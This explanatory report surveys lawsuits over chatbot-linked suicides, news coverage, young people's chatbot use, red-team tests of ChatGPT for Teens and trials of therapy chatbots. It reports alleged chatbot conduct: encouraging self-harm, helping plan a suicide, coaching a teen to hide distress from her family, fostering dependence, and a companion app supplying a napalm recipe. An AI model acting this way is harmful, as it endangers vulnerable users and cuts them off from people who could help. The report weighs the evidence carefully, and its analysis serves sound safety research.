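Families suing chatbot companies rely heavily on strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* points out that courts have typically viewed software as a service, so it is unclear whether the doctrine covers chatbots. A court could therefore reject a product liability claim because ChatGPT is a service, without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to a death.

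A federal judge allowed a lawsuit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide to proceed without deciding whether ChatGPT had influenced the killer. The judge let the case continue because a similar case in state court might not resolve the whole dispute, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide, less than a year after he began talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. She claims that he became addicted to the app and that his mental health declined sharply as a result, according to a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn. The order of events fits her account, but it would also fit a depression that began for other reasons and made the app more attractive to him.

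Character Technologies argued that the American constitution's protection of free speech covered what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 the judge rejected that argument at an early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On that reasoning, a family might win a claim over a missing age check but not one over a character's opinions about death.

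Character.AI later settled, as Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. The case ended without a verdict, so the settlement doesn't establish whether Setzer would have lived without the app.

Adam Raine, who was 16, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died in April 2025. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, his parents' complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself and even instructed him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also say ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people he loved. Their suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI.

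A complete log could show what ChatGPT told him, but the claim that it isolated him needs other evidence, such as how openly he talked to his family before September 2024 and whether that changed. Depressed teenagers often withdraw from their parents even without a chatbot.

In February 2026 a California court combined the Raines' suit with 11 others. Five of the eight cases that the plaintiffs' lawyers discussed in their request concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 years old, so a safeguard only for minors would not have covered three of them.

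By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product remains central to the litigation. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from product liability. The families reply that OpenAI made deliberate design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that these are product defects.

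### Two suits over Gemini

In March 2026 Reuters reported a lawsuit claiming that Google's Gemini "drove" a man to suicide, in a headline republished by the news site Stuff. "Drove" suggests that Gemini was the main cause of his death, which is harder to prove than that it contributed. Gemini's messages could show that it encouraged him, but not how likely he would have been to kill himself without them.

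The parents of a girl who survived filed the other suit, against Google, on 4 November 2026. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) gives the account of her lawyers, who call her Emma. She was 13 and had a school-issued laptop. In December 2025 she began heavily using AI Mode, a Gemini-powered part of Google search that had appeared in response to an ordinary query. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, late into the night.

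The lawyers quote a message in which she asked how to stop her "addiction" to asking the AI random questions. In another, she wrote that she had felt happy three months earlier and was now probably severely depressed, though nobody knew. The lawyers allege that Gemini told her she had several serious psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress and self-harm from her family. An alert from the school's monitoring software reached a former counsellor, who warned her parents. Her mother, who was out that evening, logged into the school account and saw her writing a suicide note, and her father intervened.

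The quoted messages are good evidence that she felt unable to stop and had told nobody how ill she was. They don't show whether her heavy use or her illness came first, because both began in December. A girl in a first episode of depression might well spend her nights asking a search engine what was wrong with her. But if Gemini coached her to hide her illness, that could have made it more dangerous, whatever had started it.

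Unlike Setzer and Raine, Emma survived, so doctors can examine her and ask whether she had thought of telling her parents and what held her back, though her memories may change during the lawsuit. Her case is at an early stage. It has moved from a state court to a federal one in California, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. One of her claims relies on California's new law on companion chatbots, so the court may have to decide whether a search engine's AI can count as one.

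### The October 2026 filings

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more suits filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Their examples include the products promoting suicide, assisting with it or failing to discourage it. The states used the same lawyers and their complaints share large identical passages, so the eight complaints do not represent independent investigations.

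One private suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They also allege that when he asked whether he should kill himself, it did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. He died a year after Raine, and after OpenAI had announced large improvements in how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

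According to the family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), he had no history of mental illness, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. That makes some other explanations less likely, but suicidal people can hide their distress even from the people closest to them. Emma's parents did not know about her distress until the alert.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in September that 30 of the suits concerned a single school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Other plaintiffs survived, including a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

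### How the news covers these cases

Most people learn about such cases from the news. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) analysed 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, which covered 36 cases. They coded what each article reported but did not check whether the reports were true.

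Most of the coverage is about deaths. Of the 61 articles for which the researchers could fully code the severity of the outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. Only one was about self-harm without suicidal intent. The outcome was fatal in 19 of the 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults aged 18 to 64.

These are shares of articles, not of people, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. The search terms included "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide", which would have turned up deaths even if most coverage had been about something else. The period began three weeks after the Raines sued, and 42 of the 45 articles with information about legal action mentioned a lawsuit.

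The articles often blamed the chatbot based on weak evidence. Of the 61 coded articles, 45 gave the chatbot's behaviour as the main cause, and only 4 of all 71 articles mentioned any alternative explanation. More than half didn't report whether the person had a history of mental illness. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles, and police or medical records were the main evidence in only one.

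Chung and colleagues expected many articles to make causal claims stronger than their evidence, but 33 of the 61 articles used the word "alleged", 14 used "contributed to" and only five used "caused". None of those five relied mainly on medical or police records. The worst fault in the coverage is probably omission. An article that uses "alleged" throughout can still mislead readers if it never mentions that the person had been ill for years.

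One of the researchers, writing in Stuff, compares these cases to the first reports of birth defects from thalidomide, which came before formal studies confirmed the danger. Early reports deserve attention for this reason. But thalidomide caused malformations that were otherwise very rare, so even a few cases stood out. Suicide is a leading cause of death in the United States, so, as with psychosis, some cases would follow heavy chatbot use by chance alone.

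### Users who say a chatbot stopped them

When a chatbot prevents a suicide, there is no lawsuit and usually no news story. The best-known evidence of such cases is a survey of 1,006 adult students who used Replika, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024). Thirty of them, or 3%, wrote unprompted that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that on at least one occasion it had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

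These students knew what they had been thinking at the time, which bereaved relatives can only infer. But they could still be wrong about what would have happened without Replika. Many suicidal crises pass within hours or days, and someone who spent the night talking to Replika may credit it with a change that would have happened anyway.

The sample also favours Replika. Maples and colleagues recruited only people who had used it for more than a month, which excludes those who tried it in a crisis, felt worse and deleted it, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. The 3% does not estimate how often Replika prevents suicide, or even how many users believe it did so for them. Since the answers were unprompted, others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it. The survey also does not report how many users' suicidal thoughts grew worse.

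The researchers collected the answers in late 2021, when Replika differed from today's chatbots. It combined a language model with scripted conversations, some written by clinical psychologists, and immediately referred users to a crisis line if they typed words linked to suicide. The scripts or the referral may have helped more than the companionship.

The students' reports are also easy to overstate. The paper's abstract says that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation", and a later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, repeats this. But a person can decide against an attempt and still have suicidal thoughts for months. The same review cites a test in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. Both findings could be true, since a chatbot might be company for someone on a bad night and still be unable to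 recognise an emergency.

It is plausible that chatbots have prevented some suicides. The survey gives a reason to look for such cases, but not a way to count them. If chatbots prevent some deaths and contribute to others, the difference r₁ − r₀ shows only the net effect. Suppose that in some group, careless replies caused 70 deaths and the same chatbot's companionship prevented 20. The difference would be 50. If the developer made the chatbot refuse all talk of suicide, that might prevent the 70 deaths, but the 20 people it had been helping might die.

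### Sophie Rottenberg and the counterfactual test

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American and former public health policy analyst who died by suicide in early February 2025. In the autumn of 2024, while looking for work, she told her parents she was anxious and sleeping poorly, and by late November she was using the word "depression". Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how bad things were. Months after her death, the friend found a long record on Rottenberg's laptop of her conversations with a ChatGPT therapist named Harry.

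Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the nearly 1,800-page log with NPR. It shows that Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she was hiding from everyone else, and that ChatGPT recommended 988, the suicide and crisis line that people in the United States can call or text at any time. Nobody knows whether she contacted it. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people, but this is an inference that the log can't confirm.

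Her parents chose not to sue, so no court will rule on her death and no lawyers selected the excerpts. However, Reiley campaigns for changes to the industry. OpenAI told NPR in August 2026 that it trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs, refuse requests for harmful information and encourage people to contact someone they trust or a professional. This doesn't establish how ChatGPT behaved 18 months earlier.

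Would she have lived with a different chatbot? It depends on how the other chatbot would have behaved. Suppose it had urged her, every time she mentioned suicide, to tell her therapist. For this to have saved her, she would have had to follow the advice, and the therapist would have had to act in time and succeed. If she had a 30% chance of telling the therapist, and telling the therapist had a 50% chance of preventing her death, the better chatbot would have saved her with a probability of

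0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

With these invented percentages, Rottenberg could probably have died even with a much better chatbot, but the same improvement would save about 15 of every 100 people in her position.

Researchers could send her messages to another chatbot to see how it would have replied, but this would work only until a reply differed from the original in an important way. If the other chatbot had asked in November whether her therapist knew, she would have written something else next, and the rest of the log would no longer apply. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all might have led her to tell her best friend, or left her with nobody to tell.

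A chatbot could also have alerted a human without her agreement, but she might have stopped confiding in it if she knew it could do this. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected to someone trained to assess suicide risk. If a chatbot only gives a phone number, the person has to make that connection themselves, which is especially hard for someone who is suicidal.

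It is unclear whether Rottenberg would have told a person about her suicidal thoughts if she had had no chatbot, so it is also unclear whether she would have lived. She clearly wanted to tell someone, and she had at least four people to choose from, but she was already hiding the thoughts from her therapist. Maples and colleagues cite research in which many students hid suicidal thoughts, often because they feared stigma, and in which people were more likely to disclose them anonymously. The reluctance to tell people that made ChatGPT easier to talk to might have kept her silent without it.

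Her therapist's notes could help show whether the chatbot had replaced her therapist. That would be more likely if she had talked frankly about dark thoughts before she began confiding in Harry, then stopped within weeks. If she had never mentioned such thoughts, even in earlier bad periods, she might have kept them to herself even without the chatbot. Messages to her friend would be useful for the same reason, especially unsent ones.

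It is also possible that she would have died sooner without ChatGPT. If talking to Harry got her through some nights in December, as Replika reportedly did for 30 students, then the chatbot prolonged her life but failed to get her to anyone who could treat her. Either way, the strongest criticism of ChatGPT in her case is that it had months of evidence that she was in danger, and suggesting a crisis line did not get that evidence to her therapist.

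## Children and adolescents

Sophie Rottenberg was an adult, so a chatbot that told her parents about her suicidal thoughts would have overridden her right to decide who knew. That objection is weaker for a 13-year-old girl, whose parents are responsible for her safety. OpenAI now offers to alert parents when their teenager seems to be in danger. Such measures assume that chatbots harm minors more easily than adults, which is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from research on other subjects.

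### Younger children

Young children may be quick to treat a machine as having a mind. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a policy brief from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, reports that children show AI systems much the same social behaviour, such as politeness, as they show people. One study it cites looked at how children spoke to a voice assistant. But politeness is weak evidence that children think a machine has a mind, since plenty of adults thank ChatGPT without thinking it has feelings. The claim that a five-year-old will think a current chatbot likes her, and do what it suggests for that reason, is mostly inferred from earlier research.

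The brief also reports that children are less likely to challenge an AI system, clear up a misunderstanding with it or notice its mistakes than they would be with a person. A child may accept a strange answer about a rash that an adult might question. The brief doesn't say which systems the children used, so this finding too may not apply to current chatbots.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Only 35% rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. But this is a poor test of children's judgement, because chatbots answer most factual questions correctly, and a child who has noticed this might reasonably agree. The survey also had no adults to compare the children with.

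Children depend on adults for help in a way that most adult users don't. A nine-year-old can't book a doctor's appointment, so good advice from a chatbot may achieve nothing unless a parent hears about it. Common Sense Media has direct evidence on this, though mostly for children and teenagers together. When asked whom they would turn to first about their health or body, 73% chose an adult and 12% a chatbot. Of those who used chatbots, 17% had seen or read something from one that they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of that group of about 140 had told a trusted adult.

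AI toys can bring chatbots to children too young to type. The SickKids brief gives FoloToy's Kumma as an example. Canada has strict physical, chemical and electrical safety standards for toys, but the brief identifies a gap in the rules for risks from the AI. It cites no test of how Kumma or any other toy talks to children, so its concern is based on the missing rules, not on observed harm. Testers could start by posing as children for an hour or more, since a toy that behaves well for five minutes may not do so for longer. To learn whether children believe what a toy tells them, researchers would have to watch real children use it, with their parents present.

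### Teenagers

Approval may matter more to teenagers than to adults. SickKids argues that teenagers' sensitivity to social feedback and still-developing impulse control make them more responsive to a chatbot's affirmation. The research it cites for this is on adolescent development and, in one case, social media. In Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), paediatrician Jenny Radesky similarly says that teenagers find it powerfully rewarding to feel understood, and that talking to an agreeable bot involves less friction than opening up to friends or family.

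This is an inference, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could give 15-year-olds and 40-year-olds the same flattering and neutral replies about a quarrel and see whether flattery changes the teenagers' judgement more. If it changed both groups' judgement equally, being young would not make people more vulnerable to flattery, however distressed the teenagers were to begin with. JCOTS found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors, but called the scientific evidence on minors limited.

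Teenagers differ in how much they trust AI companions. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* describes a 2025 survey in which half of teenagers distrusted advice from AI companions and 80% put real friendships first. Younger teenagers trusted the companions significantly more than older ones did, which is consistent with people learning to judge such advice with experience. These answers don't show whether teenagers follow the advice, since some people who say they distrust a chatbot will follow its advice anyway.

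### Company and mental health support

Estimates of how many young people turn to chatbots for company or comfort range from 2.4% to 72%, largely because the surveys asked different questions. The 72% comes from Common Sense Media (2025), which asked teenagers about AI companions and counted anyone who had ever tried one. *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from the California School Boards Association, adds that 52% used them at least a few times a month and 13% daily.

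The lowest figure comes from Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt's survey of students at 15 Danish high schools, described in Dolan's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* (2025). In the survey, 234 students (14.6%) said they had had a friend-like conversation with a chatbot in the past month. But when the researchers read the students' descriptions of these conversations, they found that most were practical and that only 39 students had used a chatbot socially or for emotional support.

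The biggest survey is *AI and Teenagers*, by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence. For the United States, RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the same survey of 12- to 21-year-olds in which most of those seeking advice had told nobody.

| Survey | Who answered | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
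| Common Sense Media, 2026 | 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | about 32% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales | Used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year | 25% |
| RAND | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | Asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Danish students, in Dolan | 1,599 high-school students | Had a social or supportive conversation in the past month | 2.4% |

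The middle three figures are the most useful, and suggest that roughly a fifth to a third of young people have talked to a chatbot about their feelings. The share is growing, as a similar RAND survey a year earlier found 13.1%. By November 2025, about as many young Americans had asked a chatbot for advice about their feelings as had received counselling from a professional (19.8%), and nearly 43% of those who asked a chatbot did so at least monthly.

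Teenagers with more serious problems are more likely to use chatbots for mental health support. In England and Wales, 38% of teenage victims of serious violence and 44% of teenagers who had committed it had done so, compared with 23% of other teenagers. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 71% of teenagers who suspected they had a mental health or neurodevelopmental condition, and 53% of those with a diagnosis, were getting no professional help. For teenagers without that help, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no support at all.

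Young people report many good uses of AI. Among the 9- to 17-year-olds who use it, 75% have made things with it, 49% have asked it about their future or goals, and 40% have used it to practise conversations or social skills. The last figure is 47% among those who find it harder to make friends. A shy 12-year-old may well benefit from rehearsing how to ask to join a game, though the survey doesn't show whether such practice led to any friendships.

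Most of the young Americans who sought advice about their feelings from chatbots called it helpful, but some had doubts. In a Surgo survey reported in MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, one young person said the chatbot "just tells me what I want to hear". When young people in that survey consulted a chatbot because they were struggling and felt they needed support, it didn't suggest professional help 41% of the time. That figure relies on their memory, and a few may have forgotten a suggestion they didn't want.

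OpenAI published its first report on teenage use on 7 October 2026. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to the Reuters story in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about typical teenagers but not about the heaviest users. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours on it every day, they would account for 3.6 minutes of the average, or about a quarter of all the time teenagers spend on ChatGPT. The 13-year-old who became manic after months of late-night chats would hardly have affected the average. The figures presumably also exclude teenagers whom OpenAI mistakes for adults.

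### Effects on wellbeing

Most of the evidence on how chatbots affect minors comes from surveys taken at a single point in time. In the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The organisation offers two explanations, that lonely children seek support from AI and that relying on AI displaces healthier ways of coping, but the survey can't distinguish between them.

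The 39 Danish students who used chatbots socially were lonelier than their classmates and felt less supported. They tended to start these conversations when they were lonely, in a bad mood or in need of someone to confide in, so loneliness probably explains at least some of their use. The researchers questioned each student only once, so they could not have seen any change in loneliness, though Dolan writes that frequent social users did not necessarily grow lonelier over time. Herbener warns that students interested in chatbots may have been more likely to take part.

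A German survey found closer attachments to chatbots among young people with depressive symptoms. Roughly a third of them told chatbots things they would otherwise tell only close friends or nobody, according to osna.fm's *Study Shows AI Chatbots Heighten Risky Media Consumption in German Children*. A similar share felt that a chatbot understood them better than a real person. These attachments could comfort them or lead them to stop confiding in friends, and researchers would have to follow them over time to find out.

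Diel and colleagues describe a study in which Huang and others surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots at the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A wish to escape mediated the link, which suggests that distressed teenagers were using chatbots to get away from their problems.

This is the best evidence here that distress comes first, but it doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. The sequence has three steps, from distress to a wish to escape to dependence, which is hard to establish with only two surveys. As in the trials with adults, an average can also hide serious harm to a few people.

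The month-long trials of companionship and loneliness recruited adults or university students, so their results may not apply to 14-year-olds. A teenager's friendships change faster than a 40-year-old's, and spending a month of evenings with a chatbot could do more harm at an age when people are learning how to make friends. It could also do less, since teenagers see classmates every day even when they don't seek company.

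*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review that sets out a research agenda, calls for studies that follow young users over time. It suggests starting with high-risk adolescents, such as patients from a psychiatric ward, and measuring their chatbot use and suicidal thoughts often enough to catch short-term changes. The studies would also track whether participants get treatment, because a chatbot might ease their distress but delay their seeing a doctor.

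### What testers found when they posed as minors

In 2025 Common Sense Media tested the companion apps Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. It reported that the companions readily produced sexual material, offensive stereotypes and dangerous advice, and that one shared a recipe for napalm. It recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. SickKids cites a separate simulation with distressed adolescents, in which four in ten chatbots offering therapy endorsed at least half of the harmful ideas put to them.

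The most detailed test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which draws on more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, is a set of settings and safeguards that ChatGPT turns on for users known or believed to be 13 to 17. The institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the prompts on the same kinds of account after the launch.

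Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and it told teenagers more often than before to talk to a trusted adult. But according to Fowler, who works with the institute, it named a crisis hotline in only 23% of its replies to prompts that clinicians had marked as needing a crisis resource, down from 33% before the launch. The share of replies that referred the teenager to a particular health professional also fell, from 68% to 58%. The chatbot still talked like a friend. When a tester wrote that her other friends thought she talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

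Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had judged 251 of 450 prompts to need a crisis resource. If the institute used those 251 in both rounds, ChatGPT named a hotline in about 83 replies before the launch and 58 after it, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. The cause is less certain because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the same weeks. The institute could have checked for this by also sending the prompts to adult accounts in both rounds.

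#### The missing alerts

A parent who links an account to a teenager's is supposed to receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in serious danger. Testers opened more than a dozen new linked accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on them for up to an hour, but no alert came. The set of 450 prompts produced two alerts. Fowler counts four across all the testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute infers that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

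No parent would want a separate alert for each message, so two alerts for 450 prompts is not as bad as it sounds. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying, because a warning would be most useful to parents when their daughter first mentions suicide, before she has a history of doing so.

OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were active. According to Tech Times UK, the company said that linking two accounts can take several hours because it first checks that the adult is the parent, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. Three hours may still count as "several", but Fowler says that alerts had also not arrived well after the delay OpenAI described.

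Either explanation would produce no alerts on new accounts and a few on old ones. To tell them apart, testers could link an account, use it only for homework for a week, and then mention suicide. The parent should get an alert within the hour if OpenAI is right, and no alert if the institute is right.

Avoiding false alerts might be a reason for OpenAI to wait for more evidence, though the company hasn't given it. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of 100,000 linked teenagers are in serious danger in a given month. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others would send 900 justified alerts and 1,980 false ones. Parents who get false alerts may start to ignore them, and teenagers whose parents confront them over a line in a short story may stop confiding in anyone. A system that waits for weeks of history would send fewer false alerts but miss more teenagers in a sudden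 crisis.

Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes. The institute says its funders have no say over what it publishes, and the harsh rating shows little sign of favouritism towards OpenAI.

These tests don't show how often real teenagers receive bad replies, because testers choose alarming messages on purpose and keep going for an hour. When an app gives a tester a napalm recipe, that doesn't show that any child has asked for one. Real teenagers may also get worse replies than testers do, since they may only hint at their plans, and a chatbot that misses a plain statement will probably miss a hint. Estimating how many warnings go unnoticed would require knowing how many teenagers disclose a danger, and only the companies can count that.

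### Age checks and parental controls

A company can ask for a date of birth, estimate age from how someone uses the product, or demand proof such as a driving licence. JCOTS groups all three under "age assurance". Users can easily lie about their date of birth, and demanding proof means that adults have to hand over identity documents too.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says that ChatGPT automatically gives the teenage version to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. The estimate draws on signals such as when the person is active and what they discuss. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, writing about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version, even after they repeatedly said they were 13 and it had acknowledged their age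 in a reply.

An explicit statement of age is much stronger evidence than a late bedtime. Until the system acts on such statements, the protections mainly cover teenagers who were honest about their age at registration. However, a week may be too short for the system to classify a user, and a lower threshold would put more adults in the teenage version by mistake.

Parental controls work only if a parent knows that the child uses a chatbot and links their accounts. In a 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 44% of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely. Some controls are also easy to get around. A parent can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from the message.

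As evidence that its measures work, OpenAI reports that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. But many of those chats would have ended soon anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI could withhold it from a randomly chosen half of the conversations that qualify for it.

OpenAI also said in its report on teenage use that users with access to the teenage version sent more messages about education, according to Geo News. If OpenAI compared these messages with those the same users sent before the August launch, the start of the school year could explain the increase. Neither figure measures sleep, loneliness or self-harm.

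The effect of Character.AI's limits on minors is also hard to measure. If fewer teenagers used the app, the limits would be keeping them out, but those teenagers would not necessarily be better off. Some may go back to their friends or get more sleep, while others may open an adult account or move to an app with fewer safeguards. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers across all the products they use, which few companies could do.

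OpenAI introduced the features of ChatGPT for Teens to accounts gradually, so for a while some teenagers had them and others didn't. If it chose the order at random, it could still estimate their effects by comparing how often the two groups chatted past midnight, or how many in each went on to mention self-harm.

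## How well chatbots help people in distress

Replying safely to one message, staying safe over a long conversation and improving someone's health are different things, and a chatbot can do one without the others. Suppose a man writes one evening that his family would be better off without him. The chatbot answers kindly, asks whether he is thinking of killing himself and gives him the number of a crisis line. Three weeks and 600 messages later, it may have started to agree that he is a burden. Or it may have replied just as well every evening while he remained as depressed as he was at the start.

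Some of the gap between one reply and many is arithmetic. If each reply has a chance p of being harmful, regardless of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5%, the cumulative probability is about 5% over 10 replies and 63% over 200. In a real conversation, the replies affect one another, so p can rise or fall, and a test of opening replies can't show which.

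Testing whether a chatbot improves people's mental health is harder than testing whether its replies are safe. Anyone can judge a reply's safety by reading it, but researchers have to follow people for weeks to see whether they recover. Many depressed people would get better without the chatbot, so the best evidence comes from randomised trials.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known trial tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built specifically for therapy. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list. (Dartmouth's *First Therapy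 Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial of 106 people, which leaves out the waiting list.)

According to The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, Therabot took more than 100,000 hours of human work to develop, including training on dialogues that experts had selected. It draws on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that aims to change habits of thought and behaviour. The app prompted people to use it every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

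Among people with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 fell by an average of 6.1 points after four weeks with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. People on the waiting list therefore improved more than half as much as Therabot users without any treatment, perhaps because people sign up for trials when they feel at their worst. Therabot can be credited with the difference, about 3.7 points, which is still a good result for a phone app. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with Therabot.

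A waiting list is a weak comparison, though. People on it know they are getting nothing, and the comparison can't show whether Therabot's users improved because of its therapeutic technique or would have improved as much with a daily prompt to think about their mood.

Staff also monitored the conversations. They contacted participants who seemed to be at risk and corrected Therabot when it gave an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. The trial's results therefore don't show how safe Therabot would have been without supervision.

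#### A therapy app against ChatGPT

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with an ordinary one. One group of adults had three weeks of sessions with ChatMind, an app that helps people find small practical steps out of a problem. Another group talked to ChatGPT three times a week about whatever was bothering them, and a third used neither. The analysis covered 147 people.

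On one depression questionnaire, ChatMind users improved by 0.47 standard deviations more than people without a chatbot, and ChatGPT users by 0.44 more. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression questionnaire. The benefit therefore looks uncertain, especially as participants knew which group they were in and only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions.

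The two chatbots did about equally well. But with 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.55 standard deviations or more, so ChatMind's design may help somewhat or not at all.

When Kuta and colleagues ran their trial, ChatGPT used GPT-4o, the model in most of the logs from people with delusions. The same model could ease low mood in one person and reinforce false beliefs in another. The trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so it had little chance of detecting the second effect.

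#### Older trials and what carries over

Chatbots also eased depression in older trials, at least in the short term. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features* reviews 14 studies of CBT-based chatbots, in which depression consistently eased but results for anxiety were mixed. In one study, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more than students who only received information.

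Woebot was a structured program, and many of the pooled results come from such programs. Kuta and colleagues point out that most studies in a 2023 meta-analysis tested chatbots that select from prewritten replies, and that a 2025 meta-analysis on young people included only three trials of generative chatbots. Because a program limited to replies that a clinician has approved can't write a new sentence praising a suicide plan, its safety record is little evidence of how safe ChatGPT is.

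Woebot, ChatMind and ChatGPT produced similar gains, so much of the benefit may come from something they share, such as regular attention to one's own mood. This is only a suspicion, because the comparison groups differed. But *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found little evidence of chatbots outperforming active controls, which are comparison groups given something else to do.

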